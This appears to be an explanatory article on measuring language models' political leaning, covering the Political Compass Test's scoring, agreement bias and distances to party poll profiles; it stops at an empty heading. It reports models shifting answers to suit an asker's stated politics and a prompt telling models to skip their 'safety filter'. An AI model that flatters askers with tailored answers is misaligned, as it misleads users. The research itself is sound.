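# Measuring the political leaning of language models with the Political Compass Test and distances to party response profiles

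## What does it mean to say that a language model leans left or right?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The models answer questions about taxes, abortion and immigration, and since late 2022 researchers have tried to place them on the left-right scale used for politicians and voters. Most of the studies put the models on the left. One of the latest, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026), reports that six models from five developers all came out left of centre on each of three sets of political questions.

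Researchers reach such results in two main ways. Some give the model a questionnaire with a scoring key, most often the Political Compass Test (PCT). This online test has 62 propositions and gives an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian). Others ask the model opinion-poll questions and check whether its answers are closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

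Governments, developers and researchers want to measure a model's political leaning for different reasons. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that US agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". A memorandum from the White House budget office, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to write this requirement into new contracts and allowed them to ask vendors for the results of bias evaluations, but it named no test that a model has to pass. The Pentagon followed with template contract language on October 20, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

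In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave a commercial reason for studying political bias: people will only use a chatbot to learn about the world if they trust it to be objective. Academic researchers tend to worry about voters. *Researchers* (2026), a University of Copenhagen news release, warns people against using chatbots for political advice. It reports on tests that Danish political scientists and computer scientists ran on chatbots in February and March 2026.

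### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a prompt (the text that the user and the developer supply) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

Suppose the prompt is a survey question with four options, A to D, and a request to reply with one letter. The model might give A a probability of 70 percent, B 20, C 7 and D 3. (These numbers are invented.) Usually the software draws at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, so the same prompt would produce an A about seven times in ten. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less adventurous. At temperature $T$ the software replaces each probability $p_i$ by

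$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the share of A stays at 70 percent. At $T = 0.5$ it rises to 91 percent, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 49. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer is always A. A researcher who runs the question once and gets an A therefore can't tell whether the model was nearly certain or only slightly inclined toward A.

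One remedy is to read the answer probabilities directly instead of sampling an answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the comparison with poll respondents, takes only the probabilities of the answer letters, leaves out the option of refusing, and rescales the rest to add up to 100 percent. This gives a response distribution, the share of probability on each option, which a researcher can compare with the shares in a human poll. However, developers don't always make the probabilities available. They are unavailable for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

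The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues a survey question the way such text tends to continue. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it further on examples of good replies, and often have people rate its answers so that highly rated kinds of answers become more probable.

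Post-training can shift a model's political answers even when nobody intends it to. Santurkar and colleagues scored how closely models' answers matched those of different groups of Americans, with 1 for a perfect match. The base model davinci matched liberals and very conservative people about equally (0.774 and 0.772). For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, both scores were lower, and the score for very conservative people fell further (0.721 and 0.661). The tuned model also concentrated its probability on single options, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. The two models differ in more than their post-training, and both are long out of date, so this evidence is only suggestive. Törnberg and Schimmel point to another possible effect. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on ratings plausibly rewards a model for fitting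 its answer to the person who asks.

### Two methods, two centres

In January 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 8,512 US adults about their frustrations with the federal tax system (*Top tax frustrations for Americans*, 2026). One item was the feeling that some wealthy people don't pay their fair share. This bothered 61 percent of respondents a lot, 21 percent some, 11 percent not too much and 6 percent not at all, and 1 percent gave no answer. Suppose a model gets the same item and answers "a lot".

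Whoever writes a scoring key decides beforehand whether each answer points left or right. Someone who considers it left-wing to resent the rich for paying too little tax might score "a lot" as −2, "some" as −1, "not too much" as +1 and "not at all" as +2, with negative numbers for left. The model's answer of "a lot" then gets −2, and the researcher averages this with its scores on the other items, without using any other respondent's answers. The PCT has a proposition on much the same subject ("The rich are too highly taxed") and its own weights.

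The party comparison requires answers from other respondents. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats’ top tax frustration*, 81 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans chose "a lot", including people who lean towards each party. If a model also answers "a lot", 19 percent of Democrats would have to change their answer to match it, compared with 59 percent of Republicans, so the model is nearer to the Democrats. Researchers usually measure how far the model is from each party with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability along the ordered options that turns one distribution into another. They can then report the closer-to-Democrat share, the percentage of items on which the model is nearer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

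The two methods agree so far, but they give different results for the American public as a whole. The invented key above gives the public a score of about −1.2, well to the left on a scale that ends at −2. In the party comparison, the share of the public answering "a lot" is exactly midway between the two parties' shares, 20 percentage points from each. A model that exactly reproduced the public's answers would therefore look left-wing by the first method and centrist by the second.

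Both calculations are correct. The people who write a questionnaire judge where its zero point should lie when they choose the propositions, word them and weight the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel coded the PCT by hand and found 36 propositions where agreement points right and 20 where it points left (they counted the other six as non-political). Someone who tends to agree with propositions will therefore score further right on such a test, whatever their politics.

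The party comparison places the centre between two groups of real people at a particular date, so the centre moves when their views change. The share answering "a lot" on the wealthy-people item stayed between 59 and 61 percent in all six Pew polls from 2015 to 2026. But *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who wanted the government to give more assistance to people in need rose from 38 percent in July 2021 to 45 percent in November 2025. A model that answered "more" in both years would be closer to the public in 2025, even though its answer had not changed. This problem applies to Törnberg and Schimmel, who tested their models in April 2026 against party answers collected between 2017 and 2021.

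Parties also only roughly match left and right. Kiley and colleagues sorted Americans into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions, without using party affiliation. Roughly 15 percent of Republicans fell into groups left of centre, and a similar share of Democrats fell into groups right of centre. The poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues assembled are in English and cover only the United States, so it isn't obvious what a result such as "closer to Democrats" would mean for a user in Copenhagen.

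Vought's memorandum doesn't specify which definition of the political centre to use, so an agency that wants a neutral model would need to choose one. It could ask for a score of zero on a particular test, equal distance from the two parties, or the same spread of answers as the public gives.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity help in judging any of these scores. Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when irrelevant features of the procedure change. Validity is how well the measurement captures what people take it to measure.

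Suppose a pupil takes an intelligence test in a language she only half understands. She gets 60 marks on Monday and 61 on Thursday, in a different room and with a different teacher, so the test is reliable. It is still a bad measure of her intelligence, because she loses most of her marks on vocabulary, but it may be quite a good measure of how she copes with exams in that language. It therefore makes little sense to call a test valid without saying which claim its score is supposed to support.

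There is also more than one kind of reliability, because a model can answer consistently when a question is repeated but not when it is reworded. Törnberg and Schimmel put 500 poll items to their six models four times at temperature 1.0, and mostly got the same letter each time. This suggests that random sampling has little effect on the answers, but it doesn't test the effect of wording. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) varied the wording and removed the randomness. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts" on the proposition, and disagreed when they asked for its "view". The two words don't call for different moral opinions, so the reversal counts against the reliability of the answer.

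Other changes are harder to classify, such as adding an asker cue, a sentence before the question that states who is asking (for example, a conservative Republican). If the score is meant to describe the model alone, the answers should not depend on the asker, and a shift is a defect of the measurement. But the shift is part of the result if the score is meant to describe how the model treats different people.

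### Three claims a score may support

The most modest use of a score is to report how a particular model answered a particular questionnaire, under a given prompt and on a given date. A score needs little more than reliability to support that claim. Törnberg and Schimmel criticize how people interpret such tests, but they accept the left lean as real in this sense.

A stronger claim is that the model behaves in a left-leaning or right-leaning way with its users. Röttger and colleagues object that users raise controversial subjects but seldom as a multiple-choice survey. They recommend using tests that resemble the use in question and limiting conclusions to that use. The format matters because the PCT has no neutral option, so its score cannot reflect answers that present both sides. When the Washington Post examined chatbots' written answers in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 presented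 both sides in 57 percent of cases and only a left-leaning argument in the other 43 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

OpenAI makes a similar complaint about the Political Compass and built its own test from about 500 questions, with each topic phrased in five ways from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. A second model grades the replies for faults such as one-sided coverage or dismissing the user's viewpoint. A chatbot could do well on this test and still land on the left of the PCT, since picking an option under instruction and writing a fair answer are different tasks. However, OpenAI is grading its own product. Unlike the questions in such tests, poll questions are carefully worded by experts and have already been answered by thousands of people. Their format is artificial, but whether a model's answers to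 them predict its behaviour with users has to be tested.

The strongest claim is that the model has a political position, which would mean that something in it stays roughly constant across questions, wordings and listeners, as a voter's convictions are supposed to. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that most testing assumes this without saying so, and they doubt it. On the poll items, all six of their models moved to the Republican side when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Santurkar and colleagues decline to make the claim. They use "LM opinions" for brevity, and take models to reflect the opinions of the people involved in their design.

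Inconsistent answers are weaker evidence that a model has no political position than they may seem. Survey researchers have long known that people also adjust their answers to the interviewer. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 was liberal in general but conservative on religion. According to Kiley and colleagues, most Americans are also neither consistently liberal nor consistently conservative, and we don't conclude from this that they have no politics. Judging whether a model has a position requires comparing how much its answers shift with how much stays the same, and a single score from a single prompt can't show that.

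A measured lean cannot show intent, although people often read a left lean as proof that developers put their own politics into the model. The executive order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements. But the people who wrote the training text and the people who rated the answers also shape a model, and any of these groups could give it a lean without planning to.

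## How does the Political Compass Test turn answers into a position?

The Political Compass Test adds up a respondent's answers, each of which moves the respondent a short distance along one of two axes. The test's makers have never published how much each answer counts, so researchers had to infer the scoring rule. The rule matters for language models because it determines how many answers separate a left-wing result from a centrist one, and how a tendency to agree with any statement affects a model's position.

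### The questionnaire

The political journalist Wayne Brittenden created the test, which has been online since 2001. On its website, The Political Compass describes left and right as "essentially a measure of economics", so the test scores attitudes to authority, punishment, religion and sex on a separate scale.

The 62 propositions fill six pages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, count 7 on the respondent's country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. Many are short:

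- "The freer the market, the freer the people."
- "All authority should be questioned."
- "Astrology accurately explains many things."

For each proposition the respondent chooses between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree".

The economic and social coordinates both run from −10 to +10, with negative values meaning left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis. "Libertarian" here describes people who favour personal freedom, regardless of their views on markets, so someone who wants both high taxes and legal cannabis falls in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart.

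### Recovering the scoring rule

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered the test's scoring rule by submitting 372 complete, randomly generated answer sheets to the website and recording the two coordinates it returned for each.

They then looked for a rule that is a plain sum. On either axis, such a rule has the form

$$C = b + \sum_{q=1}^{62} w_q(a_q)$$

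where $C$ is the coordinate, $b$ is a fixed starting value, $a_q$ is the respondent's answer to proposition $q$, and $w_q(a_q)$ is the number of points which that answer contributes. With four options for each of 62 propositions, there are 248 contributions to find on each axis. Debevc and colleagues turned each sheet into a row of 248 zeros and ones, with a one wherever the sheet had a tick, and used linear regression to find the contributions that best reproduced the coordinates.

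The regression can't determine all 248 numbers separately. Adding 0.1 points to all four options of a proposition and subtracting 0.1 from the starting value would leave every sheet's coordinates unchanged, because every sheet has exactly one tick on that proposition. The regression can determine only the differences between a proposition's options, but scoring a sheet requires only these differences and a starting value. With three differences per proposition and one starting value, each axis has 187 independent unknowns, so a few hundred sheets are enough.

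Debevc and colleagues fitted the rule to 322 of the sheets, then simplified it. They used two numbers instead of four for propositions whose options lay symmetrically, and elsewhere dropped options that contributed practically nothing. This left 50 numbers on the economic axis and 112 on the social axis.

They tested the rule on the 50 sheets they had held back. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.0034 points on the economic axis and 0.0033 on the social axis, and the rule accounted for more than 99.999 percent of the variance on both. If the site rounds its coordinates to two decimals, rounding alone would cause an error of about 0.003, so little of the error would be left to explain.

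The close fit also supports the assumption that the scoring rule is a sum. If the rule included a bonus for consistent answers, for example, the reconstruction would have shown visible errors. The reconstruction still only approximates the rule, which is known only to the test's makers, and they could change it without telling anyone.

In the recovered rule, 18 propositions affect only the economic coordinate and 43 affect only the social one. The remaining proposition, that a genuine free market requires restrictions on the power of multinationals to create monopolies, affects neither. Debevc and colleagues checked this by hand on the website, and the coordinates stayed the same whichever option they picked.

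Gurgurov and colleagues used an earlier public reconstruction, which has 17 economic and 45 social propositions. According to Debevc and colleagues, the two versions differ on the proposition without weight and on one other, which they found to be economic but the earlier version lists as social. The counts imply that the earlier version also lists the proposition about free markets and monopolies as social. The difference is small, but studies that use different reconstructions may give slightly different coordinates to the same answers.

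A known rule also lets researchers score probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four options of a proposition contribute −0.5, −0.3, +0.3 and +0.5 points, and that a model gives them probabilities of 0, 20, 60 and 20 percent. The expected contribution is

$$0.2 \times (-0.3) + 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.22$$

Adding up these expected contributions over all propositions gives the model's average coordinate without sampling any answers. Because the scoring rule is a sum, averaging the scores of many sampled answer sheets would lead to the same number.

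### What one answer is worth

The table gives the main properties of the two axes, as Debevc and colleagues reconstructed them. "Movement per proposition" is the distance between the two "strongly" options.

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions with weight | 18 | 43 |
| Average movement per proposition | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| Smallest and largest movement | 0.75 and 1.38 | 0.36 and 0.57 |
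| Variance under random answering | 3.91 | 1.54 |

A respondent at (−3.00, −3.00) is moderately left and moderately libertarian. Suppose she changes her answer to "The freer the market, the freer the people" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If this proposition has the average economic weight, she moves 1.11 points to the right, to (−1.89, −3.00). She then changes her answer to "All authority should be questioned" from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". If this proposition has the average social weight, she moves 0.47 points towards the authoritarian end, to (−1.89, −2.53).

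One economic answer counts for more than two social ones, because both axes are 20 points long but the economic axis has only 18 propositions and the social axis has 43. An economic proposition is therefore worth 1.11 points on average, and a social one 0.47. Three complete reversals of average weight would take the respondent from −3 to just right of the economic centre. She would need seven to move about as far on the social axis.

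The difference in weight also makes the economic coordinate noisier. Suppose someone ticks options at random. Each proposition then adds an independent random movement, and the variances of these movements add up. If an axis has $n$ equally weighted propositions, each one spans $20/n$ points, and the variance of the coordinate is

$$n \cdot c \cdot \left(\frac{20}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{400\,c}{n}$$

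where $c$ depends on how the four options are spaced. Fewer propositions therefore mean more variance, even though the axis is equally long. With the same spacing on both axes, the formula predicts that the economic variance is 43/18, or 2.4 times, the social variance. The ratio that Debevc and colleagues calculated from the actual weights is 2.5.

Random answering produces scores with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about three in ten random answer sheets would land at least 2 points from the centre on the economic axis, and about one in ten on the social axis. An economic score of −2 from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a model responds to the content of the propositions at all.

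Language models mostly don't answer at random, and Debevc and colleagues found that the total variance in the models' positions was similar on the two axes. The models' uncertainty between options added more noise to the economic coordinate than to the social one, but the social coordinate was more sensitive to changes in the prompt.

### What happens to a respondent who tends to agree

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. This bias has little effect on the result of a questionnaire where agreement counts as left-leaning as often as right-leaning, because the errors cancel out.

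The PCT lacks this balance, given the 36 right-pointing and 20 left-pointing propositions counted by Törnberg and Schimmel. They score answers on a scale of their own, where "strongly agree" counts +2, "agree" +1, "disagree" −1 and "strongly disagree" −2. They reverse the sign wherever agreement points left, and then take the average. Someone who answers "agree" 62 times scores

$$\frac{36 - 20}{62} \approx +0.26$$

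which is slightly right of centre.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that even a neutral or mildly acquiescent respondent would score about +0.26. That overstates the effect, because +0.26 is the score for agreeing with every proposition. Random answers average zero, and someone who answered at random but automatically agreed with every fifth proposition would score only about +0.05.

Törnberg and Schimmel's scale differs from the official coordinates. It ends at 2 instead of 10 and has only one dimension, so wanting stricter discipline in schools counts as right-wing in the same way as wanting lower taxes. It also gives all political propositions equal weight. Their coding treats six propositions, such as the one about astrology, as having no political content, but these do have weight in the official rule if the reconstruction by Debevc and colleagues is right. The proposition about monopolies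 has no official weight but counts as left-wing in Törnberg and Schimmel's coding.

Agreement bias moves a respondent far along the test's official social axis but leaves them near the centre of the economic axis. Debevc and colleagues found that agreeing shifts the score one way on nine of the economic propositions and the other way on the other nine, so the effects largely cancel. Agreeing shifts the score one way on 31 of the 43 social propositions and the other way on the remaining 12.

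Debevc and colleagues report that someone who always chooses "strongly disagree" lands at about (0, +4.36), on the authoritarian side, but the plus sign is probably wrong. The size of the drift fits the other figures. The split leaves a surplus of 19 propositions, and a "strongly" answer of average weight lies about 0.235 points from the middle, which gives roughly 4.5 points.

One reason is the wording. Törnberg and Schimmel coded agreement as right-leaning on 25 social propositions and left-leaning on only 10. Many of the 25 express authoritarian views, such as that parents sometimes have to spank their children or that punishment matters more than rehabilitation. Someone who strongly disagrees with all of them should come out as libertarian. The proportions also nearly match, with a surplus of 15 out of 35 (43 percent) in the hand coding and 19 out of 43 (44 percent) in the reconstruction.

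The other reason comes from an experiment by Debevc and colleagues. In some runs, they told the models to accept each proposition's premise "without applying a safety filter". They tested this in English with 12 model variants that wrote a short answer before choosing an option. With this instruction, the social coordinate was higher for all 12, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points, while the economic coordinate changed by between −0.01 and +0.81. Agreement rose most for the proposition that one's own race has superior qualities, by 1.32 steps on the four-step answer scale. If more agreement moves a model up, towards the authoritarian end, then constant disagreement should move it down. Answering "strongly disagree" to every proposition therefore probably gives a position of about (0, −4.36).

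This experiment also shows how much a model's willingness to agree with statements can affect its score. However, it doesn't test agreement bias alone, because an instruction that mentions a safety filter may especially affect how models respond to offensive statements. Models otherwise reject these statements, which are mostly authoritarian in this questionnaire.

It is hard to tell from models' PCT answers whether they have an agreement bias without such prompting. Gurgurov and colleagues found that all seven of their models chose the two "disagree" options slightly more often than the two "agree" options. By Törnberg and Schimmel's coding, a consistently left-wing and libertarian respondent would disagree with 36 of the political propositions and agree with only 20. A slight majority of "disagree" answers could therefore come from a model with a weak left-libertarian lean and no agreement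 bias, or from one with a strong lean and a tendency to agree.

Researchers can check whether a model is answering by content or merely agreeing by also presenting each proposition in negated form. A model that merely agrees will agree with both versions instead of switching sides. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte included negated statements in their tests of ChatGPT and still found a left-libertarian lean.

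Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the imbalance strengthens their finding, since their models scored left on a questionnaire that favours the right. This holds for models that tend to agree with statements, but when a model tends to reject them, the imbalance adds to a left-wing or libertarian score.

### What the centre stands for

Under the reconstructed rule, (0, 0) is the average position of someone who picks answers at random, and a country's average voter may land elsewhere.

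The same coordinates can mean very different things in different countries, although the Political Compass describes the test as "applicable to all democracies". Strongly rejecting the death penalty, for example, moves a Dane and an American the same distance towards the libertarian end. The Dane holds the mainstream view of her country, since no member of the European Union has the death penalty, while the American takes a side in an ongoing dispute.

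The makers' centre also differs from the centre of American politics. They have placed Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate for president in 2016, on the right of their economic axis. A model that gave the answers they expect from her would therefore count as economically right-wing on the PCT, although a comparison with party supporters would presumably put it closer to the Democrats.

The test's age causes a similar problem. As far as Debevc and colleagues know, the makers have not substantially revised the propositions or the weights since 2001. Canada, Germany and many American states have legalized cannabis since then, but someone who thinks that possessing it should not be a crime still gets the same libertarian points. No proposition deals with newer disputes such as those over gender identity or the regulation of social media.

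People in the political mainstream probably answer some propositions in much the same way. Most would presumably reject the claims that their race is superior, that people with serious inheritable disabilities should not be allowed to have children, and that a one-party state has the advantage of avoiding arguments. With average weights, strongly rejecting these three puts a respondent about 0.7 points on the libertarian side. On the economic axis, many conservatives would agree that governments should penalize businesses that mislead the public, which Törnberg and Schimmel code as a left-wing answer. Someone with quite ordinary views can therefore get a mildly libertarian-left score.

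Distance from the centre is also ambiguous, because it mixes the direction of the answers with their strength. Debevc and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to answer as a centrist. With this instruction, the share of answers that used one of the "strongly" options fell from 61 to 21 percent on economic questions and from 57 to 26 percent on social questions. But the share of economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71 to 64 percent, and the libertarian share of social answers hardly changed (70 and 71 percent). The instruction thus mainly made the model choose milder options, while most of its answers stayed on the same side.

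A respondent can also reach the centre by holding strong views that cancel out, or by ignoring the propositions, as some small models do. A researcher can't distinguish these cases from moderation by the coordinates alone and has to look at the individual answers.

Debevc and colleagues conclude that PCT coordinates are best read as relative positions within a fixed, historical framework. On that reading, a score of −4 can show that one model answered further to the left than another under the same conditions, but not that the model is to the left of the public. That comparison would require a representative sample of the public to answer the same 62 propositions, and visitors to a political website who choose to take the test are not a representative sample.

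## How is the distance to Democrats' and Republicans' answers calculated?

Pew's polls include answers from representative samples of the public, which the PCT lacks. Santurkar and colleagues developed a method for comparing a model with these samples, and Törnberg and Schimmel still used it in 2026, with small changes.

### From a poll to a party profile

OpinionQA is a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Santurkar and colleagues took from 15 polls. The polls' respondents belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 people who regularly answer surveys for payment. Pew invites people at a random sample of home addresses to join. Each poll had between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents.

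Some groups are still too rare in the sample, partly because not everyone replies, so Pew gives each respondent a weight. If the sample contains too few young men, for example, each young man counts for more. The Democrats' share for an option is the total weight of the Democrats who chose it, divided by the total weight of all Democrats who answered the question. The shares for all the questions make up the Democrats' response profile.

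Studies differ in whom they count as a Democrat. Santurkar and colleagues used a question that also offered "independent" and "something else". *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35 percent of respondents in one of the 2021 polls were Democrats and 29 percent Republicans, so more than a third belonged to neither group. Törnberg and Schimmel also counted people who only lean towards a party. These leaners probably hold milder views, so including them would bring the two profiles closer together.

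The method also needs a position for each option, so Santurkar and colleagues number the options in the order the poll lists them. For example, "a great deal" might be 1 and "not at all" 4. Unlike a scoring key, this numbering doesn't imply which end is left-wing.

Santurkar and colleagues number the answer options in order, with two exceptions. "Refused" has no natural place in that order, so they leave it out and compare refusal rates separately. A model that refuses nine times in ten and otherwise picks option 1 therefore gets the same distances as a model that always picks option 1. The second exception is a hedging option at the end of the list, such as "no difference" after "men are better" and "women are better". Numbering these options 1, 2 and 3 would put "no difference" further from "men are better" than "women are better" is. They instead place the hedging option at the mean of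 the other options, which is 1.5 here.

### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is also called the earth mover's distance because it measures the work of moving probability between options as if it were earth. Moving half of the probability by one option takes as much work as moving a quarter of it by two.

For options in a row, the calculation requires only cumulative shares. The cumulative share $F(k)$ is the share of answers on option $k$ or any option before it. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over $N$ options,

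$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left| F_P(k) - F_Q(k) \right|$$

If 50 percent of Democrats' answers and 20 percent of a model's answers are on option 1, then 30 percent of the model's answers have to cross the boundary between options 1 and 2 to match the Democrats. At every boundary, the amount that has to cross is the difference between the two cumulative shares up to that boundary. The total movement is the sum of these amounts.

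A question with five options allows more movement than one with two. Santurkar and colleagues therefore divide by $N-1$, the distance between the two ends of the scale:

$$d(P,Q) = \frac{W(P,Q)}{N-1}$$

This normalized distance, $d$, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when all the answers in one are at one end of the scale and all the answers in the other are at the opposite end. Santurkar and colleagues report $1-d$, which they call alignment.

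The divisor $N-1$ is wrong for questions with a hedging option. When the options are at positions 1, 1.5 and 2, the largest possible distance is 1 but $N-1$ is 2, so applying the formula literally halves every distance. Törnberg and Schimmel divide by the maximum distance instead, which avoids the problem. If the positions are unevenly spaced, one also has to put the options in order and multiply each difference in cumulative shares by the gap to the next position.

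### A worked example

The shares in this table are invented.

| | Shares on options 1 to 4 | Cumulative shares after options 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 |
| Republicans | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Model | 0.20, 0.60, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.95 |

Writing $M$, $D$ and $R$ for the model, the Democrats and the Republicans, the distances are

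$$d(M,D) = \frac{0.30 + 0 + 0}{3} = 0.10$$

$$d(M,R) = \frac{0.10 + 0.50 + 0.35}{3} \approx 0.32$$

$$d(D,R) = \frac{0.40 + 0.50 + 0.35}{3} \approx 0.42$$

The model is closer to the Democrats. It differs from them only in putting 30 percentage points more on option 2 and 30 fewer on option 1. The third distance is the size of the partisan gap.

Numbering the options 1 to 4 makes every step equally long, but many people would say that "agree" is further from "disagree" than from "strongly agree". On Törnberg and Schimmel's scale for the PCT, which has no zero, the middle step is twice as long as the others. With that spacing, the three distances in the example become 0.08, 0.36 and 0.44. The change is small, but it could reverse the result on a question where the model is almost equally far from both parties.

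### Measures that ignore the order of the options

Statisticians have other ways of comparing two distributions. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k \left| p_k - q_k \right|$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence adds up the logarithms of the ratios between the shares, weighted by the first distribution:

$$KL(P \| Q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

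The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the two distributions' Kullback-Leibler divergences from their average.

All three compare the shares option by option, so shuffling the options would not change their values. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question to which every human answers "a great deal". One model always answers "a fair amount", the next option, and another always answers "not at all", the last of four.

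| Measure | Model answers "a fair amount" | Model answers "not at all" |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler (humans first) | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon (in bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Normalized Wasserstein | 0.33 | 1 |

Only the Wasserstein distance is smaller for "a fair amount", which is the closer answer. The same thing happens in less extreme cases, such as the worked example, where the total variation distance from the Republicans is 0.50 for both the model and the Democrats, although a good part of the model's answers are one step closer to the Republican end.

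The Kullback-Leibler divergence also becomes infinite whenever the model gives no probability to an option that some people chose. It can still be useful for training. Suh and colleagues used it to train models to predict poll results, because it penalizes a model for giving too little probability to popular answers, but they evaluated the predictions with the Wasserstein distance.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) ranks OpinionQA questions by the total variation distance between Democrats' and Republicans' answers and keeps those with the largest distances. A question on which Democrats say "very important" and Republicans say "somewhat important" can then rank as high as one on which they choose opposite ends of the scale. Both measures give the same number for questions with two options.

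The Wasserstein distance is the wrong choice if the options have no order, since the result would depend on how they were listed. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) predicted voting in six countries, using the Wasserstein distance to compare distributions over age or income and the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare distributions over gender.

### What a single distance leaves out

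The distance doesn't show which side of a party's average answer a model is on. In the worked example, a model that always picks option 1 and a model that always picks option 2 are both 0.25 from the Democrats. The average Democratic answer is 1.75, so option 1 is more extreme than the average Democrat and option 2 is slightly on the Republican side. The models' distances to the Republicans do differ, at 0.67 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

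The distance also combines differences in the average answer with differences in the spread of answers. For example, a polarized model might choose option 1 half the time and option 4 the other half, while a moderate model splits its answers evenly between options 2 and 3. Both models average 2.5 and are 0.23 from the Republicans, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the polarized model, 0.5 for the moderate one and 1.0 for the Republicans. Reporting the differences in mean and standard deviation alongside the Wasserstein distance, as *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) does, would show how the two models differ.

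A model can be closer to Democrats than to Republicans without being close to either. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 was an average distance of 0.28 from Democrats and 0.32 from Republicans. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the parties are more than 0.2 apart on only 293 of 1,540 questions from the same polls. The model was thus further from both parties, on average, than the parties are from each other on most questions.

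Finally, chance makes distances too large. Two samples from the same population almost never give identical shares, and these differences can't cancel out because a distance is never negative (Hung 2026, *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*). For a population with the Democrats' shares in the worked example, two simple random samples of 1,000 people would on average be about 0.013 apart, and two samples of 100 about 0.04. This hardly matters for the two big parties in a Pew poll, but it does for small groups or for a model that has answered only a few times. Bootstrapping, the usual way to get an error margin, doesn't remove the bias. Hung recommends pooling the respondents of both groups, then repeatedly splitting them at random into groups of the original sizes and recalculating the distance. This shows how large a distance to expect from chance alone.

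### Combining many questions

Researchers usually summarize the results either by averaging the model's distance to each party over all questions or by calculating the closer-to-Democrat share, the share of questions on which the model is nearer to the Democrats.

The mean distance keeps the size of each difference, but it mixes a model's political lean with how well its answers match both parties' answers overall. In Santurkar and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's small base model ada was 0.196 from Democrats and 0.195 from Republicans. It had practically no lean, yet it was much closer to Democrats than text-davinci-003 was. Detecting a lean therefore requires comparing the same model's distances to the two parties.

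A low distance doesn't require any knowledge of politics either. Suh and colleagues calculated the distance between an even spread over all answer options and the real answers of 22 groups of Americans to 500 contentious OpinionQA questions. The average was 0.178 (which seems to be normalized, judging by its size). Resampling the human respondents gave 0.031, which is about as close as any prediction can be expected to get.

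The closer-to-Democrat share does not account for the size of the differences. A question with distances of 0.10 to the Democrats and 0.32 to the Republicans counts the same as one with distances of 0.200 and 0.201. The share can therefore disagree with the mean distances. Suppose a model is closer to the Republicans by 0.01 on nine questions and closer to the Democrats by 0.40 on a tenth. Its closer-to-Democrat share is 10 percent, yet its mean distance to the Democrats is 0.031 smaller than its mean distance to the Republicans.

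A model without any political tendency could get a share other than 50 percent, so 50 percent is not necessarily neutral. In the worked example, an even spread over the four options is 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.17 from the Republicans, because the Republicans' answers are more evenly spread. If one party's answers were more evenly spread on most questions, a model that guessed evenly would seem to lean towards that party. A researcher can check for this by running the calculation for an even spread on the same questions.

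### Why the most divisive questions dominate the average

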